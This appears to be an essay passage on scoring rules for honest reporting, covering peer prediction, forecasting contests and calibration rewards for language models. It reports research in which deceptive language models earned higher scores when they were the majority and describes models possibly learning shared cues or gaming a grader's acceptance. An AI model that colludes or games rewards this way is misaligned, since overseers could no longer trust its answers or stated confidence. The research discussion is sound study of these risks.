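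This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough. In the experiments, scores identified honest models better as the numbers grew, although the training test used only four participants and one expert. But the theorem deals only with differences between priors. If the whole population starts with the same mistaken belief, a larger sample will share the mistake, even if every participant is honest.

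### How agreement comes apart from truth

A common source is the simplest cause of shared errors. The two Covid teams had published models, and people who think Philadelphia is a capital have all heard of Philadelphia. Language models share much of their training text, so two of them may agree only because they learned from the same text. Using models from different companies helps only to the extent that they learned from different material.

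Participants may also agree because they follow a cue that is easier to judge than the truth, like the jurors who went by the length of a description. This can happen without conspiring. If people tend to say "true" whenever a claim sounds familiar, each participant only has to notice that familiarity predicts the others' answers better than careful thought does.

Training could lead language models to do the same. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, the expert predicted whole answers of 300 to 1,000 words, mostly reasoning. A phrase that models always use would earn no reward, because the expert already expects it. But models might learn to open with a particular method whenever a question contains certain words. One answer would then help the expert predict the next, even if the method was wrong.

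The method can also reward deception when enough participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and models from different families, to see whether the method only rewards resemblance to the majority. Small experts kept their advantage, so resemblance to the majority isn't the whole explanation. Qiu and colleagues leave guarantees against collusion to future work.

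### From checkable questions to distant and moral ones

Supporters of scoring forecasts against other forecasts can argue that forecasters are in much the same position on a distant question as on a checkable one. On 5 June 2021, nobody knew the oil price for 30 June. Someone predicting the panel's forecast had to work out what well-informed people would conclude, and the natural way to do that was to study oil prices. She would have the same reason to study pandemics if the question were about pandemic deaths over the next century. The alternative is often to leave opinions unscored, and the unscored group did worst in the experiment.

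Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call predictions of other people's forecasts a "silver-standard" measure, to be treated warily as a stand-in for real accuracy. For every distant event, they would ask forecasters to predict both the event and the other team's median forecast. Forecasters would learn within days how well they had done on the second question. The authors would trust the measure only if it made estimates less noisy or less biased, or helped predict things that people can check. They argue that the work would be worth doing even if the gains were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.

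A panel of superforecasters is arguably worth predicting because its members have had feedback. They earned their reputation on questions whose answers soon became known, so anyone with bad methods had a chance to find out. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the next hundred years, but a panel might be as confident and united about 2120 as about next month. A forecaster scored against the panel's answer would still do best to predict that answer, and her score would be just as good if the panel knew nothing.

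This objection seems right about questions a century away, but an organiser can test how quickly the problem grows. She could score forecasts over one month, one year and five years against both the panel and the outcome, to see how fast the two sets of scores diverge. If they still match well at five years, she could reasonably give the panel some weight at ten. The evidence so far comes mostly from much shorter periods, so it gives little support for using the panel's agreement to measure accuracy over a century.

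Moral questions don't allow even this test. Moral cases that now seem settled wouldn't help, because their answers come from today's consensus, which agreement among people today is bound to match. A moral realist might argue that agreement is better evidence when it comes from societies with different religions, interests and histories, because they are less likely to share a source of error. That is a good reason to prefer a varied panel, but people everywhere share a psychology that could lead them all to the same false moral belief. With general-knowledge claims, Stinson and colleagues could look up the answers and find that most people were wrong about three in ten of them. Nobody can work out that figure for moral claims, so a high peer score on a moral claim shows only that an answer fits well with other people's.

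## Whether people and AI systems report honestly under these scores

Under a proper score, honest reporting is the best strategy for a reporter who wants the best expected score and can tell which report earns it. Some people have other goals, and others misjudge the incentives. Both problems can arise whichever of the four views supplies the outcome.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Suppose an organiser pays a forecaster $100 × (1 − (r − y)²), where r is her report and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she cared only about her average payment, she would report 0.7. But suppose she values a payment by its square root, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to her as $25. Leaving out a constant factor, she then wants to maximise

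0.7 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.3 × √(1 − r²),

and her best report is about 0.65.

An honest report pays $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.65 pays $87.75 or $57.75. The lower report costs her 25 cents on average, but it narrows the gap between the two payments from $40 to $30. With the same attitude to risk, someone who believed the chance of rain was 0.9 would report about 0.83. People who enjoy risk would exaggerate instead, so readers can't undo the distortion unless they know how each forecaster feels about risk.

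Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose paying forecasters with a chance at a fixed prize. The organiser draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays $100 if the forecaster's Brier penalty is below it. A report of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 if it rains, which gives a 91% chance of winning, and 0.49 if it doesn't, which gives a 51% chance. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her overall chance of winning is 79% if she reports 0.7 and 78.75% if she reports 0.65. Because she gets either $100 or nothing, she should choose the report with the best chance of winning, whatever her attitude to risk.

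In Hossain and Okui's experiments, people's reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the ordinary squared-error payment. Each person tried both methods. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found that the results still held when each person used only one.

### Explaining the payment can make reports worse

The prize lottery removes one reason to misreport, but people still have to recognise that honesty gives them the best chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that information about the incentives made people's reports less honest. They also let people choose directly among the payment options behind the reports. Most people didn't pick the option that is best in theory, so difficulty in stating a probability can't fully explain the misreporting.

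The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports error rates above 40% when people had clear information about the incentives. Only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. False reports leaned towards the centre of the scale, which the paper attributes to participants' mistaken view of the incentives.

Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.9 has the best chance of the prize if she reports 0.9, but the numbers could mislead her. Reporting 0.9 gives her a 99% chance if the event happens and a 19% chance if it doesn't. Reporting 0.8 changes those chances to 96% and 36%. Losing 3 percentage points to gain 17 may seem worthwhile, but she expects to lose the 3 nine times as often as she gains the 17, so her overall chance falls from 91% to 90%. That loss is so small that experience would hardly correct the mistake.

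Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre, but they didn't run a new experiment. Their result doesn't contradict the finding by Erkal and colleagues, who compared the prize lottery with the squared-error payment, because the lottery can produce better reports than that payment and still produce many false ones.

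In the working paper, people were most honest when the researchers withheld the numbers behind the incentives. An organiser could therefore tell forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance, without showing them the formula. They would have to trust her, and this won't work for long on a public forecasting website, where anyone can look up the scoring rule.

### Recognising things that don't exist

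The Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, is even harder to explain than the prize lottery. Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested whether it works on people in five experiments, reported in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. In the first four, participants said which names, products and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was lying, careless or mistaken.

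In the first experiment, 133 people answered questions about 72 items. The researchers paid $25 to the top-scoring third of the truth-serum group and to a random third of the control group. They also paid some people in each group 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, with 117 people and 60 items, the researchers paid people according to their truth-serum score on each item and showed them each payment immediately. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents. The table gives the share of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

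| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus for each item recognised | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum cancelled almost all of the exaggeration that the bonus caused, and people in the truth-serum groups recognised about as many real items as the control group. But Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. In the first experiment, claiming to recognise everything would have earned about $4 more in bonuses, less than the $8.33 expected value of a one-in-three chance of $25. The result is weak evidence about people with a stronger reason to lie, such as embarrassment about a moral opinion.

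The researchers had also told participants that the score rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it and that the journal *Science* had published it. This announcement alone might have made participants more honest. So in the third experiment, 27 people saw their payment after each item but got no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. By the last quarter, they claimed significantly fewer than the second experiment's control group had.

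People can therefore learn from the payments alone. But the payments in the third experiment were based on scores from the second, where the researchers had asked for honesty, so they already favoured honest answers. A group without such a start might do worse. When Weaver and Prelec calculated truth-serum scores for the people in the first experiment who had only the bonus, claiming to recognise an invented item scored higher on average than denying it. These people exaggerated more than they expected others to, so false answers were more common than they had predicted.

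In the fourth experiment, everyone earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised. One group had signed an oath to tell the truth, and the other was scored with the truth serum. The oath group claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for the truth-serum group.

In the last experiment, which came closest to a moral question, people voted on whether to donate $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American public arts fund. In a real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. Under the truth serum, 47% were in favour in a hypothetical vote, or 50% if they had practised with the scoring first. Weaver and Prelec conclude that the truth serum eliminated the bias, but the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so a fairly large bias could have remained. They also mention an earlier study by Barrage and Lee in which the truth serum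 only reduced a similar bias.

In both truth-serum groups, votes in favour scored higher than votes against, so the fall from 76% can't have come from people chasing the better-paid answer. They probably believed the announcement that honesty would pay. Weaver and Prelec say that fully explaining the formula might do more harm than good, which fits what Danz and colleagues found for the prize lottery.

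### When only the winner gets a prize

Most forecasting contests reward the highest-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone according to their score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first has the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she reports a probability above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, and her chance rises to 80%. The score is still proper, but she is trying to maximise her chance of winning instead of her expected score.

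Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science website Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. He said afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely forecasts as well as the games and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a contest with five questions and prizes for the top three. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities and reported them won a prize 13.5% of the time against 30 others. She raised this to 17.3% by distorting her forecasts on two questions. In a related simulation, the gain from distorting a single forecast became much smaller once there were about ten questions, because luck then mattered less.

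Witkowski and colleagues prove that a forecasting contest can make honesty strictly best only if it picks the winner partly by chance. Once the other forecasts are fixed, each report wins under some outcomes and loses under others. There are finitely many patterns of wins and losses but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must have the same chance of winning.

Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

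1/n + (1/n) × (her score − the average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier penalty. These chances always add up to 1. She can't influence the other forecasters' scores, so she does best to maximise her own expected score by being honest. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says so and a 49.4% chance if she says 0.95. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter here either, since there is only one prize.

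A simpler lottery that gave forecasters tickets in proportion to their scores wouldn't work, because the total number of tickets would vary with the outcome. A point would then be worth more under some outcomes than others, and forecasters would shift their reports towards less likely outcomes. The logarithmic score doesn't work with lotteries because its penalties have no limit.

The drawback of the lottery is that skill has little effect on who wins. Each forecaster's chance of winning is at most 2/n, so even the best of 200 forecasters has at most a 1% chance of the prize. When there are many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest running a separate lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

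The lotteries may need many questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.9. By a rough calculation, ranking them by average Brier score picks the better one 95% of the time after about 60 questions, while the lotteries need about 1,700. Few contests are that long, so an organiser who wants to find the best forecaster may prefer to rank by score and accept some exaggerated forecasts.

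Ranking by average score creates other problems even if every report is honest. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 should skip any question where the true probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, even if she knows it exactly, because answering such questions would, on average, worsen her score. Contestants also have a reason to withhold useful information, and one top-ten forecaster on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less for this reason.

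### A belief of 10% and a best report of 74%

Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and other sites on the same software used a scoring rule that wasn't proper. They averaged a forecaster's Brier penalties over the days a question was open. As with the two-year question under the first view, this gives too much weight to early forecasts on questions that close early.

Sempere and Lawsen prove that the distortion can be huge. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an event happens after two weeks. Otherwise, the question resolves No after a year. In that case, the forecast for the first two weeks counts for only 2 weeks out of 52. A forecaster who reports p for the first two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected penalty of

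0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²,

which is lowest when p is about 0.74.

They also consider a question that stays open for two years unless an event with a 1% chance happens within the first day. They say the best first-day report is 99.86%, but their formula gives about 88%. On a question about nuclear war, either figure would dangerously overstate the risk.

It is less clear whether forecasters exploited the rule. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's probability started very high, as the rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone did this deliberately, and suggest that people may have learned it from their scores. A single question is weak evidence, since the crowd may have misjudged Thai politics.

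Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during the government-funded forecasting tournament in which it became known, but the other participants voted not to change the rule. The platform for its own superforecasters uses a proper score.

### Rewards for a language model's confidence

Developers can also use proper scores to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. Because the training objective is the average reward, it doesn't need a correction for risk aversion. But training can make any flaw in the reward much worse, because it reinforces whatever scored well.

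The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty:

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

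p² − (q − p)².

The first term is highest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero when the stated confidence equals p. The reward therefore favours both accurate answers and honest confidence.

The logarithmic score would fail here, although it is strictly proper. Suppose the best available answer has a 20% chance of being right. With honest confidence, its expected reward is

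0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 = −0.30.

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, because zero confidence is a perfect forecast for a wrong answer. Training would therefore favour deliberately wrong answers in this case, and whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier penalty, a real attempt is better because it earns 0.04 rather than 0.

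If the bonus for a right answer were five times larger, only answers with less than about a 2% chance of being right would score worse than a deliberate error. But no finite bonus removes the problem, because the logarithmic score rises too steeply near zero. Damani and colleagues prove that their approach works with any bounded proper score if the bonus is large enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same warning and presents the Brier version as a direct replacement for the usual reward.

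Damani and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model from 2024. They trained the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. They tested the trained model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and science. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence.

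| | Usual reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: right answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other questions: right answers | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other questions: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The model trained with the usual reward was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, as we would expect from a model that always claims to be certain.

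A model that assigned 62% confidence to every answer would also be well calibrated on HotpotQA, with a Brier penalty of 0.24. The model trained with the Brier penalty had a lower penalty, 0.21, so it had learned something about which of its answers were right. But most of the improvement could have come from learning how often it was right overall.

Training with the Brier penalty affected calibration more than instructions did. Merely telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The error of the model trained with the penalty rose only to 0.09 when it was stopped from reasoning about uncertainty.

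### Whether calibration carries over to new tasks

On new tasks, the model trained with the Brier penalty was much better calibrated than the one trained with the usual reward. It also improved on the original model, whose stated confidence was off by 40 percentage points on average, but it was still off by about 21. Damani and colleagues also asked it the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers. When only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, so the model could still be highly confident in answers that contradicted each other.

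Chandak and colleagues used the same reward to train a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on their forecasting questions drawn from the news. Many of these questions are very hard, and the reward gives a model little reason to try them. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.05², or 0.0025. About 40% of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

The researchers fixed this by adding another point for a right answer. The same guess then has an expected reward of 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so reporting confidence honestly is still best. The model became more accurate on held-out validation questions, and its combined score for accuracy and confidence was as good as before.

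On 302 test questions about events between May and August 2025, the final model had a better combined score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about 15 times its size. It was also better calibrated than before on three general tests unrelated to news forecasting.

The improvement carried over less well between types of question. Training only on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister, didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved open-ended forecasts. The final model was therefore trained on both.

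Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the model's long-term forecasts were consistent with the laws of probability. They report improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency, but their detailed results show average improvements of 15% and 4%. The model got worse on both measures in one basic check, which tests whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

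These results show how well the models' stated confidence matches their success rates. We can at least imagine that a person holds a belief before she reports it. But training changes the model itself as well as its reports, so good calibration doesn't show that the model has reported a belief it already had.

It also matters who decides that an answer is right. Chandak and colleagues used a smaller language model to grade answers during training, and they found through manual checks that this kind of grading was at least 95% accurate. But an explanation of why a lie was wrong is harder to check than a name. If a model grades such explanations, the reward teaches the trained model to state how confident it is that the grader will accept its answer. In 2026, Lyu and colleagues trained for graded answers against many people's ratings instead of relying on a single grader.
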